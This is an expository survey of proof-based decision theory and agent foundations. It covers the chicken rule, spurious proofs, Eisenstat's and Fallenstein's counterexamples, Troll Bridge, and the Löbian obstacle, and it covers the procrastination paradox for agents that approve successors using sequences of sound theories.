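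Some spurious proofs remain, but they do no harm. Suppose 5 and 10 are the only possible payoffs, and the agent breaks ties in favor of taking 10. Taking 10 provably gives the best possible payoff, so the theory can prove that the agent takes 10. It then proves, spuriously, that taking 5 would pay 10. This creates a tie, which the agent breaks by taking 10. Fallenstein concludes that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious proofs.

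Benson-Tilsen asked whether a good search order could replace the chicken rule, and found that only one kind of order guarantees the best payoff. For every action, the search must start with a payoff at least as high as any that is possible. If the theory ruled out an action, the agent would record this first payoff for it, so the search order serves the same purpose as the chicken rule.

A later theorem of Benson-Tilsen's covers all agents that always halt, whatever they do with the oracle's answers. It makes these assumptions:

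- The theory is PA. The agent has finitely many actions, and payoffs are natural numbers with no upper limit.
- The agent learns about the world only by asking whether PA proves A()=a → U()=u for particular a and u.
- For every action, PA proves at least one payoff.
- The agent halts on every pattern of answers in which each action has either exactly one provable payoff or, because PA rules the action out, all of them.

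A simple world is a fixed table that gives each action a payoff. The theorem states that any agent that gets the highest payoff in every simple world must follow the chicken rule. The agent takes an action that PA proves it won't take, if there is one, and otherwise takes the action with the highest provable payoff. The order in which it checks the actions may depend on the payoffs of those it has already checked.

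The choice between 5 and 10 illustrates the idea of the proof. If the agent gets the answers it would get if PA ruled out both actions, it still has to take one of them, say 5. Suppose it also takes 5 when it gets the answers it would get if PA ruled out only 10. Then it takes 5 whenever PA rules out 10, and PA can prove this by running the agent on both sets of answers. So PA proves □(A()≠10) → A()≠10, and by Löb's theorem PA rules out 10.

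This argument doesn't depend on the payoff for taking 10. If we raise it to 1,000,000, the agent still takes 5, so it isn't optimal in every simple world. An optimal agent must therefore take 10 in response to the second pattern, as the chicken rule requires. Only then can PA leave both actions open, so that the agent sees one payoff for each and can compare them. With more actions, the proof repeatedly takes the action the agent has just picked and replaces "ruled out" with that action's actual payoff. The agent's real choice is the first action it picks twice.

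The theorem doesn't show that every optimal agent follows the rule. Benson-Tilsen notes that an agent might fail to halt on some pattern that never occurs and still be optimal. The assumption that PA proves a payoff for every action also excludes many worlds with several agents. If another agent has its own oracle, PA can't prove that this oracle ever answers no, so PA may be unable to prove what any action leads to.

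The proof uses the soundness of PA to show that the agent gets the last pattern of answers rather than an earlier one. In each earlier pattern, PA rules out the action the agent takes in response, so if the oracle gave those answers, PA would have proved a false sentence. Σ1-soundness is enough here. In a simple world, the agent's choice depends only on which actions PA rules out, so the false sentence would be equivalent in PA to a Boolean combination of Σ1 sentences, and a Σ1-sound theory proves no false sentence of that kind. The step fails if we replace PA with PA plus "PA is inconsistent". An agent with the chicken rule then gets the pattern in which the theory rules out the second action but not the first, and it takes the second.

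## Why a sound theory can still mislead about actions not taken

A sound theory and the chicken rule are enough for the agent to choose well when a fixed table gives the payoffs, but not when a payoff depends on what PA can prove. In that case, the agent may find exactly one payoff for each action and still reject the better action, even though every theorem is true.

### The models in which the agent acts differently

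By Gödel's completeness theorem, T proves A()=a → U()=u exactly when U()=u in every model of T in which A()=a. An agent that looks for such proofs therefore judges action a by what happens in those models. Fallenstein's *Third-person counterfactuals* calls the models of PA "impossible possible worlds" for this reason.

If T is sound and the agent takes a, the standard model is one of the models of T in which "A()=a" holds, so any payoff T proves for a must be correct. If the agent doesn't take a, "A()=a" is false in the standard model, so every model of T in which it holds is nonstandard.

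Suppose Slepnev's agent uses PA, and PA proves a payoff for each action. These proofs are real, so they exist in every model. In a model where the chicken rule doesn't apply, no action has a second provable payoff, because two different payoffs would rule the action out. The agent then compares the same payoffs as in reality and makes the same choice. So the agent takes a different action a in a model only if the chicken rule makes it do so, which means that some element of the model codes a "proof" that the agent will not take a. Because PA is sound, it has no real proof that the agent will not take a, so this element is nonstandard.

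This does no harm in Newcomb's problem. The agent actually takes only the second box. It takes both boxes only in models that contain a nonstandard proof that it doesn't take both. In those models, U() still just runs A() and does some arithmetic, so taking both boxes pays 1,000, which is the correct payoff.

Nonstandard models can matter when two agents play each other. For example, two players might run Slepnev's algorithm with PA in a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. In the chicken step, the first player checks defection first and the second checks cooperation first. In a model where PA is inconsistent, everything has a proof, so each player takes the action it checks first, and the payoffs are 5 and 0. Any payoff PA proves must also hold in that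 model, so PA could prove no payoff other than 5 for the first player's defecting and no payoff other than 0 for the second player's cooperating.

Suppose the first player finds the proof that defecting pays 5. It defects, and since PA is sound, the second player cooperates. But the second player cooperates only if defecting provably pays it no more than 0, which is impossible because defecting always pays at least 1. So there is no proof that defecting pays the first player 5, and the first player fails to choose an action because of a seemingly irrelevant difference in checking order.

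### Eisenstat's example

In that game PA proves too little. Sam Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a short example in which PA proves something misleading. Action 1 has payoff 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. Action 2 has payoff 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves A()=1 → U()=10, and otherwise takes action 2. PA is consistent, so a program that takes action 1 unconditionally gets 10.

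The following argument can be carried out in PA:

1. Suppose A()=1. Then PA proves A()=1 → U()=10, because the agent takes action 1 for no other reason.
2. PA can verify that this proof exists, so it also proves A()=1.
3. PA therefore proves U()=10. The world pays 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves Con(PA).
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is inconsistent, so action 1 pays 0.

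PA therefore proves A()=1 → U()=0. By the same argument, if the agent took action 1, PA would be inconsistent. PA is consistent, so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

The theorem is true of the ordinary numbers, but only because the agent doesn't take action 1. The chicken rule doesn't block this kind of spurious proof, because PA doesn't prove A()≠1. If PA did, it would also prove A()=1 → U()=10, so the agent would take action 1, and PA's theorem A()≠1 would be false.

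There are models of PA in which the agent takes action 1, and PA is inconsistent in all of them. In such a model, a nonstandard "proof" of 0=1 yields a "proof" of A()=1 → U()=10, so the agent takes action 1. Because PA is inconsistent there, the payoff of action 1 is 0.

Slepnev's agent can avoid this loss if its chicken step checks action 2 first. In any model where PA is inconsistent, the agent then takes action 2. It takes action 1 only in models where PA is consistent, and in those models action 1 yields 10. So PA proves A()=1 → U()=10, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 10.

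If the agent checks action 1 first, it gets 5. Suppose PA proves A()=1 → U()=0. Since 0 is less than 5, the agent would then take action 1 only under the chicken rule. But PA proves that the agent won't take the first action it checks only if PA is inconsistent, and in that case action 1 does pay 0. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves A()=1 → U()=0. Whether action 1 "would pay" 10 or 0 therefore depends on the order in which the agent checks for proofs that don't exist.

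### A world that looks for proofs about the agent

Fallenstein followed *Third-person counterfactuals* with an example in which the chicken rule's condition appears in the world itself. With payoffs in place of ranked outcomes, action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it yields 0.

A sound theory never proves that an agent avoids an action it in fact takes. So any agent that takes action 1 gets 10.

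Fallenstein's agent has no separate chicken step, because its search order has the same effect. It goes through the payoffs from highest to lowest. At each payoff it considers action 1 and then action 2, and it takes the first action that PA proves leads to that payoff.

Let X be the sentence "if the agent takes action 1, then PA proves that it doesn't". PA can reason:

1. Suppose PA proves X. Then PA proves A()=1 → U()=0, because action 1 pays 0 exactly when such a proof exists.
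2. PA also proves A()=2 → U()=5, so the search never goes below 5.
3. If the agent takes action 1, it must therefore have found a proof that action 1 pays 10 or a proof that it pays 5.
4. Either of these, combined with A()=1 → U()=0, gives PA a proof of A()≠1.

Steps 3 and 4 establish X on the assumption that PA proves X. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves X, and so proves that action 1 pays 0. If the agent took action 1, X would give a PA proof that the agent doesn't take action 1, which is impossible because PA is sound. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5.

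This example is uncomfortable because *Third-person counterfactuals* had just proposed a test for whether such implications mean anything. Under its definition, action a leads to payoff u if PA proves A()=a → U()=u and does not prove A()≠a. The definition gives no answer if PA rules the action out, because then there are no models in which the agent takes it, or if the models in which the agent takes it differ in the payoff. If every action leads to some payoff, the problem is "fully informative", and Fallenstein proves that the agent then takes an action that leads to the best payoff.

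The test does catch some bad cases. Consider a program that always takes the third of three actions. PA proves that it takes neither of the others, and the definition rightly leaves their payoffs undefined. Or suppose action 1 gets the prize if PA is consistent and action 2 gets it otherwise. PA can't prove which action gets the prize, so the definition again leaves the payoffs undefined, and nobody should expect the agent to do well.

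In Fallenstein's example, however, PA proves one payoff for each action, 0 and 5. It doesn't rule out action 2, because the agent takes that action. It doesn't rule out action 1 either, because the agent would have taken action 1 if PA had ruled it out. So the problem is fully informative, and the agent's choice is optimal by the definition.

### Is the theory too weak?

An agent that reasons in PA plus Con(PA) gets 10 in both examples. In Eisenstat's, the new axiom directly implies that action 1 yields 10. In Fallenstein's, the world still searches for proofs in PA. If PA is inconsistent, so is the stronger theory, and the agent takes action 1 because its search finds that action first. PA proves this implication, so if PA also proved A()≠1, it would prove Con(PA) and therefore be inconsistent. The stronger theory proves that PA is consistent, hence that PA does not prove A()≠1, hence that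 action 1 yields 10.

A general result about fair problems underlies this. A problem is fair if the payoff depends only on which action an agent takes, not on how it came to take it. In *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, Fallenstein considers agents and worlds built from □, "and", "or" and "not", and problems that PA can prove to be fair. The proof-based agent does at least as well as any rival of this type if the proof-based agent's theory is sound and proves which action the rival takes and what the rival earns. According to a comment on the post, the extra axiom can always be a consistency statement: Con(PA), the consistency of PA plus Con(PA), or a later statement in this sequence. The result also holds for agents with the chicken rule.

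But no single theory is strong enough for every fair problem. Every agent has what Fallenstein calls an "evil" problem, in which the world computes what that agent does in the problem, then pays 5 to anyone who does the same and 10 to anyone who does something else. The agent gets 5, while a trivial program that always takes another action gets 10. Reasoning in a stronger theory produces a different agent, which can get 10 on the first agent's evil problem but has an evil problem of its own. Eisenstat's example can also be adapted to a stronger theory. If both the agent and the world use PA plus Con(PA) instead of PA, the stronger agent gets only 5. Fallenstein also notes that each stronger theory has its own version of the other example.

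Fallenstein distinguishes two questions to show that the problem is more than the familiar one of PA sometimes being too weak. The first is whether another agent would have done better, and on an evil problem one would have. The second is whether this agent would have done better by acting differently. On an evil problem it wouldn't have, because the world works out the agent's choice, whatever it is, so a different choice would also have matched and paid 5. PA gives the right answer here. In Fallenstein's example, the agent would intuitively have got 10 by acting differently, but PA proves that it would have got 0.

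A stronger theory doesn't change that conclusion. A commenter on *Third-person counterfactuals* suggested amending the definition so that a leads to u if adding some true sentence φ to PA yields a proof of A()=a → U()=u without ruling out a. But PA already proves that action 1 has a payoff of 0. Any φ that yields a proof that the payoff is 10 therefore rules out action 1, so it doesn't meet the amended definition. Extra axioms can still help to build a better agent.

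### Is the world unfair?

We can't reasonably expect an agent to win in every world whose payoff depends on proofs about the agent. Suppose one world pays if PA proves that the agent takes action 1, and a second pays if PA proves that it takes action 2. A program that always takes the required action can win in either world, but no agent that consults only proofs about its world can win in both. In a model of PA in which the statement "PA is inconsistent" holds, every such agent finds a proof of every statement it checks, so it takes the same action in both worlds. If an agent won in both, PA would prove that it takes action 1 in one and action 2 in the other. PA would therefore prove its own consistency, which is impossible if PA is consistent.

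Fallenstein's world is milder. It is fair, since everyone who takes action 1 gets 10 and everyone who takes action 2 gets 5, but PA can't prove that it is. Fallenstein suspected this without working it out. One program might always take action 1, while another takes action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if not. In reality, both take action 1 and get 10. But PA has models that contain no proof of 0=1 but do contain a nonstandard "proof" of ¬Con(PA). In such a model both programs take action 1, but there is also a "proof" that the second doesn't, so the second gets 0 while the first gets 10.

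The payoffs in Eisenstat's world depend on the action and on whether PA is consistent, which is a fixed fact about numbers, and not on proofs about the agent. PA also proves that this world is fair. The agent still ends up with 5, so objecting to payoffs that depend on proofs about the agent doesn't explain this case. The most likely source of the problem is then the reading of "if I took action 1".

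### Reasoning from the action back to its cause

Eisenstat locates the mistake in the first step of the proof, where PA goes from "the agent takes action 1" to "its proof search succeeded". This inference is valid because the search causes the action. But someone asking what payoff action 1 would give wants to know what results from the action, and an inference from the action back to its cause is "causally backwards" for that purpose.

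Demski's *Troll Bridge* retells the example as a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses for a bad reason, which here means that the agent's theory is inconsistent. The agent proves that if it crosses, the bridge blows up, so it doesn't cross.

The argument against crossing seems circular when the agent uses it to decide whether to cross, though some readers found it sensible. According to the argument, if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is safe. It has then proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent and should not cross. An outside observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, but the agent is still deciding whether to cross. A chess player would reason similarly if they rejected a queen sacrifice that forces mate in four because only bad players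 put their queen in danger, and a bad player would bungle the mate. The player would be treating the move itself as evidence of incompetence before finding anything wrong with it.

A more modest defense is that PA can neither prove nor disprove its own consistency, so an agent using PA can't be expected to know the payoff of action 1. This would be a good reason for the agent to have no opinion. As Eisenstat points out, one might reasonably divide one's probability between 0 and 10, but it is strange for an account of counterfactuals to assign certainty to the less plausible answer.

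The mistake doesn't require nonstandard models. Eisenstat also considers an agent that searches only proofs up to some length n. This search is finite, so PA can prove that the agent takes action 2. PA therefore proves A()≠1, and the agent takes action 1 in no model of PA. It follows that PA proves both that if the agent takes action 1 it gets 0, and that if it takes action 1 it gets 10. But the argument for 0 still works, and the length of its proof grows only like the logarithm of n. Every proof of 10 must be longer than n, because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1.

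Eisenstat's title refers to an informal conjecture by Scott Garrabrant that if "φ implies ψ" has a much shorter proof than "φ implies not-ψ", then ψ is what would happen if φ were true. In this example, the conjecture picks the wrong payoff. In the version without a length limit, it also implies that PA would be inconsistent if the agent took action 1, even though the agent's action cannot affect whether PA is consistent.

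Agents that use probabilities instead of proofs can go wrong in the same way. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe an agent that is almost certain to take an inferior action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. The agent follows evidential decision theory, so it rates each action by the expected payoff given that it takes that action. Given that it takes the best action, it has probably been damaged and should pay a large sum to have itself reset, so it gives that action a low rating. The nonstandard proof in Eisenstat's example plays the same role as the cosmic rays, because it is the only thing that could make the agent take action 1, and its existence would also mean a low payoff.

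### Attempts at a better counterfactual

Causal decision theory has a remedy for the cosmic ray problem. It represents the situation as a graph with arrows from causes to effects, removes the arrows leading into the agent's action, sets the action directly, and traces only its effects. In Eisenstat's example, this would mean cutting the link from the proof search to the action. PA would then remain consistent, and action 1 would yield a payoff of 10.

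Nobody has a satisfactory way to do this for logical facts. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, consider a graph in which the agent's algorithm has its own node, so that changing it changes every copy at once. This gives the right answer in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical player, where ordinary causal surgery changes only one player's move. But building the graph requires finding the algorithm in a description of the world, where it may appear in another programming language or as an opponent that matches the agent 80% of the time. It also requires specifying which other mathematical facts change with the agent's output. For example, the graph needs an arrow to an opponent that has reasoned about the agent without containing a copy of it.

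Proof search, their second attempt, avoids both problems. But a proof may use any valid inference, including one from the action to its cause, and Eisenstat's example relies on this. Removing the chicken rule wouldn't help, because Eisenstat's agent doesn't use it, and the agents that Benson-Tilsen proved need the rule would go back to acting on spurious proofs.

Later proposals mostly change what a counterfactual is supposed to be. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* discusses a view on which the problem of choosing between 5 and 10 is "solved by decree", meaning that if the agent's reasoning implies that taking the 10 would be worse, then it would be worse. On that view Eisenstat's agent makes no mistake, which is hard to accept when any program that simply takes action 1 gets 10. *CDT=EDT=UDT* pursues the idea that causal and evidential reasoning, done properly, give the same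 answers, so no separate kind of counterfactual is needed. Its author had adopted this framework largely for lack of good alternatives, and a note at the top now withdraws support for the direction the post took. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* is more hopeful. It describes the problem as "mostly settled", provided some mathematics works out, but notes that the detailed theory doesn't exist yet.

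## Leaving a task to later agents

The agents described so far act only once. An agent that can rewrite its own program, or build another agent to carry on its work, also has to judge what a later agent will do. If the later agent acts on proofs too, that judgment depends on whether what it proves is true. An agent has trouble establishing this even for an exact copy of itself.

### Why an agent cannot approve its own copy

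*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with two parts. An untrusted suggester proposes an action, together with a proof in T that the action is at least as good as a fixed fallback, such as doing nothing. A verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the fallback otherwise. Anyone who believes T's theorems can see that this agent never does worse than the fallback.

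Suppose the proposed action replaces the agent with a successor that has the same design, theory and fallback. T can prove from the successor's code that the successor will take either the fallback or an action that T proves to be at least as good as the fallback. To approve the successor, the agent still has to infer "this action is at least as good" from "T proves that this action is at least as good". It needs □φ → φ for every sentence φ stating that a particular action is at least as good as the fallback.

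By Löb's theorem, T proves □φ → φ only if it proves φ. T would therefore have to prove in advance that every possible action is at least as good as the fallback, even the terrible ones. So the agent can't approve its copy by this argument, although the copy is exactly as reliable as the agent. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle. The agent can still approve a successor if it can prove directly what the successor will do, for example because the successor's program contains a single fixed action.

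The obstacle also affects Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself once it proves that the rewrite is an improvement. The machine has a further problem because its fallback is to carry on as it is. If its theory were inconsistent, it might accept any proposal, including, by luck, the best one. It can't rule this out, so it can't prove that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

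### The procrastination paradox

Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or leave the job to its unchanged self at the next step. It might reason that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button gets pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it can wait. The same reasoning applies at every step, and nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

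An agent with a consistent theory T avoids the paradox if its successors use the same theory. Suppose the same program runs at every step, with no clock. It waits if T proves that it presses the button later, and otherwise it presses immediately. Since every step is alike, the program presses later exactly when it presses now, so "the program presses later" is equivalent to its own unprovability in T, like Gödel's sentence G. A consistent T does not prove this sentence, so the program presses the button at the first step. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the paradox, and they warn that removing the obstacle can bring the paradox back.

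One way to remove the obstacle is to give each agent a different theory. Let T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on be a computable sequence of theories, each of which proves that the next is Σ2-sound. Agent n acts at step n and has an oracle for provability in Tₙ. Let Lₙ be the sentence "some agent after agent n presses the button". Agent n waits if Tₙ proves Lₙ, and otherwise it presses. Tₙ can then prove Lₙ as follows:

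1. Agent n+1 either presses or waits.
2. If it presses, Lₙ is true.
3. If it waits, Tₙ₊₁ proves Lₙ₊₁.
4. Tₙ₊₁ is Σ2-sound, so Lₙ₊₁ is true and some agent after agent n+1 presses. That agent also comes after agent n, so Lₙ is true.

So agent n waits. The argument works for every n, so nobody presses the button. Every Lₙ is false, even though Tₙ proves it.

Each theory has a false theorem, so all its models are nonstandard. For each ordinary number m, Tₙ also verifies the proof that makes agent m wait, so it proves that agent m does not press the button. The agent that presses the button therefore has a nonstandard number in every model of Tₙ. As with the search machine, the payoff provably comes, but nobody will see it.

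In a 2013 note on the paradox, Yudkowsky stated a theorem of Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong: if each theory in an infinite sequence extends PA and proves the next one sound, then all of the theories have only nonstandard models. Here, a theory proves the next one sound if it proves □φ → φ for every formula φ, where □ means provability in the next theory. A commenter pointed out that the proof also requires a formula of arithmetic that defines the sequence, because otherwise the theories could not express "some later agent presses". Agents that run on computers meet this condition because they need a computable sequence.

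### How much soundness the paradox needs

Step 4 needs each theory to prove the next one Σ2-sound. Σ1-soundness is not enough, because "some later agent presses" is a Σ2 sentence, although it looks Σ1. An agent with an oracle presses when no number codes a certain proof, which is a Π1 condition, and "some later agent" adds an existential quantifier in front of it.

This difference determines whether the theories can be trustworthy. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, prove that there is no computable sequence of theories in which the first is Σ2-sound and each proves that the next is Σ2-sound. The example of the waiting agents gives a short proof of this, because T₀ would prove the false Σ2 sentence L₀. Pakhomov and Walsh instead consider a theory with an axiom that such a sequence exists. Dropping the first member leaves another such sequence, and they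 use this to show that the theory proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent.

They also prove that there is a computable sequence of Σ1-sound theories, each of which proves the next one Σ1-sound. The construction counts down from a nonstandard number. It starts from elementary arithmetic, a theory much weaker than PA, and uses a fragment of PA that allows induction only for Σ2 properties. Theory number n adds an axiom with two parts:

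- Some number p codes a proof, in the fragment, of a false Σ1 sentence.
- If one starts with elementary arithmetic and adds a statement of Σ1-soundness p−n times, each time for the theory reached so far, the result is still Σ1-sound.

The fragment is sound, so no ordinary number is such a p. Elementary arithmetic can prove this for each ordinary number, so theory n proves that p is greater than n and that at least one addition remains. From this it derives that theory n+1, whose count is one lower, is Σ1-sound. The count does not reach zero at any ordinary step. The axiom is false, but it leads to no false Σ1 theorem, just as adding the false axiom "PA is not Σ1-sound" to PA gives a theory that is still Σ1-sound.

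Łełyk and Walsh construct a sequence with the same property in which every theory is sound. Theory n is PA plus the statement that theory n+1 is Σ1-sound, but the statement becomes an axiom only after a search has found a witness for every Σ1 sentence that has a proof with a code up to n in a certain stronger theory. The stronger theory is Σ1-sound, so every search succeeds. Łełyk and Walsh show that all the theories in the sequence are then Σ1-sound, so the added statements are true.

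Agents that use these sound theories do get the button pressed. If nobody pressed it, every agent would have waited because of a proof that a later agent would press it. The conclusion of that proof would be false, which is impossible in a sound theory.

If the agents have a time limit instead of an oracle, set by a simple formula such as 2ⁿ, a computer can check whether each one presses. "Some later agent presses" is then a Σ1 sentence, so Σ1-soundness is enough for step 4. If every agent had time to find its proof, they would all wait, and each theory would prove a false Σ1 sentence. This can't happen in Łełyk and Walsh's sequence, because its theories are Σ1-sound. The searches for witnesses take longer as n grows, and eventually an agent runs out of time and presses.

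Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov asked whether more complicated sequences could avoid the limit on Σ2-soundness. If a sequence is not computable, a theory may not be able to prove which theory comes next. Łełyk and Walsh therefore require each theory to prove that a next theory exists and that whichever theory the defining formula picks out is Σ2-sound. No Σ2 formula defines such a sequence, but a Π2 formula does. With a Π2 definition, "some later agent presses" becomes a Σ3 sentence, so Σ2-soundness no longer supports step 4. A Π1 formula is enough if it lists each theory's axioms instead of picking out a program that lists them.

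### Consistent theories that mislead every agent

The simplest way to define a sequence in which each theory proves the next one fully sound is to let Tₙ be PA plus □φ → φ for every φ, where □ means provability in Tₙ₊₁. This looks circular, because each theory is defined in terms of the next. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* records a proof by Will Sawin, with contributions from Fallenstein, that exactly one sequence fits such a definition.

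Unfortunately, the theories in this sequence are all inconsistent. PA can prove the general statement that, for every n, Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁). A theorem credited to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay says that this is impossible for a computable sequence of consistent theories that extend PA. To see why, let C be the sentence "some theory in the sequence is consistent", and reason in PA plus C:

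1. Some Tₙ is consistent.
2. Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), so it proves C.
3. Tₙ also contains PA, so PA plus C is consistent.

PA plus C therefore proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent, and PA refutes C. Since PA is sound, no theory in the sequence is consistent.

In 1988 Albert Visser found a way around this, which Łełyk and Walsh adapt. Tₙ is PA plus the soundness axioms for Tₙ₊₁ if no number from 0 to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, and just PA otherwise. If ZF is consistent, the condition always holds, and each theory proves the next one sound. But PA can't prove that the condition always holds, because that would amount to proving ZF consistent. The theories are all consistent if ZF is.

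Agents using these theories all wait, and the theories prove a false Σ1 sentence, that ZF is inconsistent. If none of the numbers from 0 to m codes a contradiction in ZF, then Tₘ has the axioms it needs for steps 1 to 4, so agent m waits. PA proves this for all m at once, so it also proves that if any agent presses the button, ZF is inconsistent. Since Tₙ proves that some agent presses, it proves that ZF is inconsistent. An agent that used Tₙ would therefore give up a guaranteed payoff of 5 to start a machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF.

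### Proving only that the next theory is consistent

Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* describes a safer sequence, which came from joint work with Paul Christiano at a workshop in December 2013. Each Tₙ is PA plus the axiom "if n does not code a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". If ZFC is consistent, PA can verify for any particular n that n does not code a contradiction in ZFC, so Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁).

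To show that T₀ is consistent, Fallenstein first argues inside ZFC:

1. Suppose ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction in it.
2. The condition in Tₙ's axiom is then false, so the axiom adds nothing and Tₙ proves the same theorems as PA.
3. Tₙ₋₁ is therefore equivalent to PA plus Con(PA), Tₙ₋₂ to PA plus the consistency of that theory, and so on down to T₀.
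4. All of these theories are consistent, so T₀ is consistent.

So ZFC proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC would prove this, and therefore prove its own consistency, so ZFC would be inconsistent too. T₀ is therefore consistent if ZFC is. T₀ proves the Π1 sentence Con(T₁), and since a consistent theory's Π1 theorems are true, T₁ is consistent. The same argument shows that T₂ and every later theory are consistent. Each theory's extra axiom is then true, so all the theories are sound.

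Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay had already answered a question of Haim Gaifman's by showing that a computable sequence of sound theories can have this property. The table below compares what each theory can prove about the next.

| Each theory proves that the next is | Computable sequence | Theorems of the next agent's theory that an agent can accept |
|---|---|---|
| consistent | exists, with every theory sound | Π1, such as "the machine never charges a fine" |
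| Σ1-sound | exists, with every theory sound | Σ1 and Π2, such as "the machine pays in every round" |
| Σ2-sound or fully sound | exists only if no theory in it is Σ2-sound | also Σ2, such as "the fines eventually stop", but some of these are false |

An endless line of agents can use Fallenstein's theories to pass on the goal "do not destroy the world", as long as a computer could check whether the world has been destroyed by a given time. But the agents can't accept a successor just because it has proved that someone will eventually press a button.

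The theories in the sequence also get weaker. Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves, plus Con(Tₙ₊₁), which Tₙ₊₁ does not prove. Fallenstein argues that the loss is limited. Logicians measure a theory's strength by an ordinal, and ordinals can't decrease forever, so all the theories from some point on have the same ordinal.

One commenter asked why anyone would use the later theories when T₀ proves everything they do. The reply was that an agent using T₀ can build a successor that uses T₁ but not one that uses T₀. Besides, any sound theory becomes stronger when we add a statement of its consistency, so the objection would count against using any sound theory.

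### Is the paradox a missing base case?

Another commenter compared the paradox to a recursion without a base case. Each agent's argument relies on a later agent, and no agent has an independent reason to press. If every chain of successors had to end, someone would press the button.

This describes what the actual agents do well, but it doesn't identify an invalid step in the proof. Tₙ proves that some later agent presses and, by induction, that there is a first such agent. In every model of Tₙ, the chain of waiting agents ends, but at a nonstandard agent.

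The comparison suggests a remedy. Fallenstein and Soares let T₀ be ZFC and form each later theory by adding soundness axioms for the previous one. An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on down to T₀. The button gets pressed after at most seven delays, because an agent that uses T₀ can't justify waiting for another agent that uses T₀. But the limit also applies to useful changes, so this method allows at most seven rewrites. Starting with a higher-numbered theory allows more, but still a finite number.

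*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* counts the steps of the task instead. In its puzzle, someone either offers a program chocolate or asks it to accept another program as its successor. The program must always say yes to chocolate, and it loses if it or any later successor refuses. Suppose program X accepts Y whenever PA proves "if X never loses, Y never loses". X then accepts itself, but it also accepts a program Y that refuses chocolate:

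1. Suppose PA proves that X accepts Y.
2. PA also proves that Y loses, so it proves that X loses.
3. PA therefore proves "if X never loses, Y never loses", because the premise is false.
4. So X accepts Y.

PA can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves that X accepts Y. X does accept Y, and loses.

A better program X accepts Y only if PA proves that, for every n, if X can't lose within n steps, then Y can't either. X still accepts itself. The base case is that X can't lose within one step, because it always takes the chocolate. No successor it accepts can lose within one step either, so X can't lose within two steps, and so on. The method works because the goal is to avoid something at every step. It doesn't work for a goal such as "press the button at some point", because there is no first step at which failure would show.

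### Discounting the future

Some readers doubted that the paradox matters, since no real task can go on forever. The usual reply is that even with endless time, a person can see at once that the way to get the button pressed is to press it, so the formal reasoning has left something out. The mistake also occurs at the first step, because the first agent's reason for waiting is false. If the world ends a thousand steps later, the button is still unpressed.

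If the agent cares less about later steps, it has a reason to act now. Suppose step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ, starting from t=0, and pressing the button earns a reward of 1 at that step. Pressing at step 0 is worth 1, and waiting is worth at most 1/2, so the agent presses.

With discounting, agents can also use an endless sequence of sound theories. Fallenstein and Soares assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the weights have a finite sum, and that a computer can calculate both. The claim "plan a is at least as good as plan b" then means that, for all steps s and t, plan a's weighted rewards up to step s plus the most it could earn afterwards are at least as great as plan b's weighted rewards up to step t. A computer can check this for any given s and t, so the claim is Π1. In a sequence like Fallenstein's, each agent can accept such claims from the next agent, with no limit on the number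 of rewrites.

The drawback of discounting is that the agent can no longer be indifferent to when something happens, and anything far enough in the future hardly counts. One participant in the discussion asked whether a wonderful civilization that lasted for some finite time and then died could be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely. Under discounting, there is always a finite length of time for which this is true.

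### Reflective oracles and other uses of probability

A reflective oracle answers questions about the probable outputs of programs that can themselves consult the oracle. It sometimes answers at random, which avoids contradictions that a deterministic oracle would run into. Agents with such an oracle might be able to reason about each other without the paradox.

Suppose agent n must press if the probability that a later agent presses is below 1, and may press or wait otherwise. Let bₙ be the oracle's probability that agent n or a later agent presses. If bₙ were below 1, then bₙ₊₁ would be too, since it covers fewer agents. Agent n would then have to press, which would make bₙ equal to 1, a contradiction. So bₙ is 1 for every n.

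But this doesn't require any particular agent to press the button. The oracle can consistently assign probability 1 to the button being pressed while every agent waits. Its answer about each agent is supported only by its answer about the next one. This setup has no formal theory, and so no nonstandard model, but the agents fail in the same way. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system by Christiano and colleagues, which uses probabilities instead of proofs, fails almost identically.

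Discounting may help here too, because it reduces the effect of late actions on the payoff to very little. Uncertainty about successors can also help. If every successor has some chance of failing to press, an agent may do better by pressing the button itself, depending on how much it values a later press.

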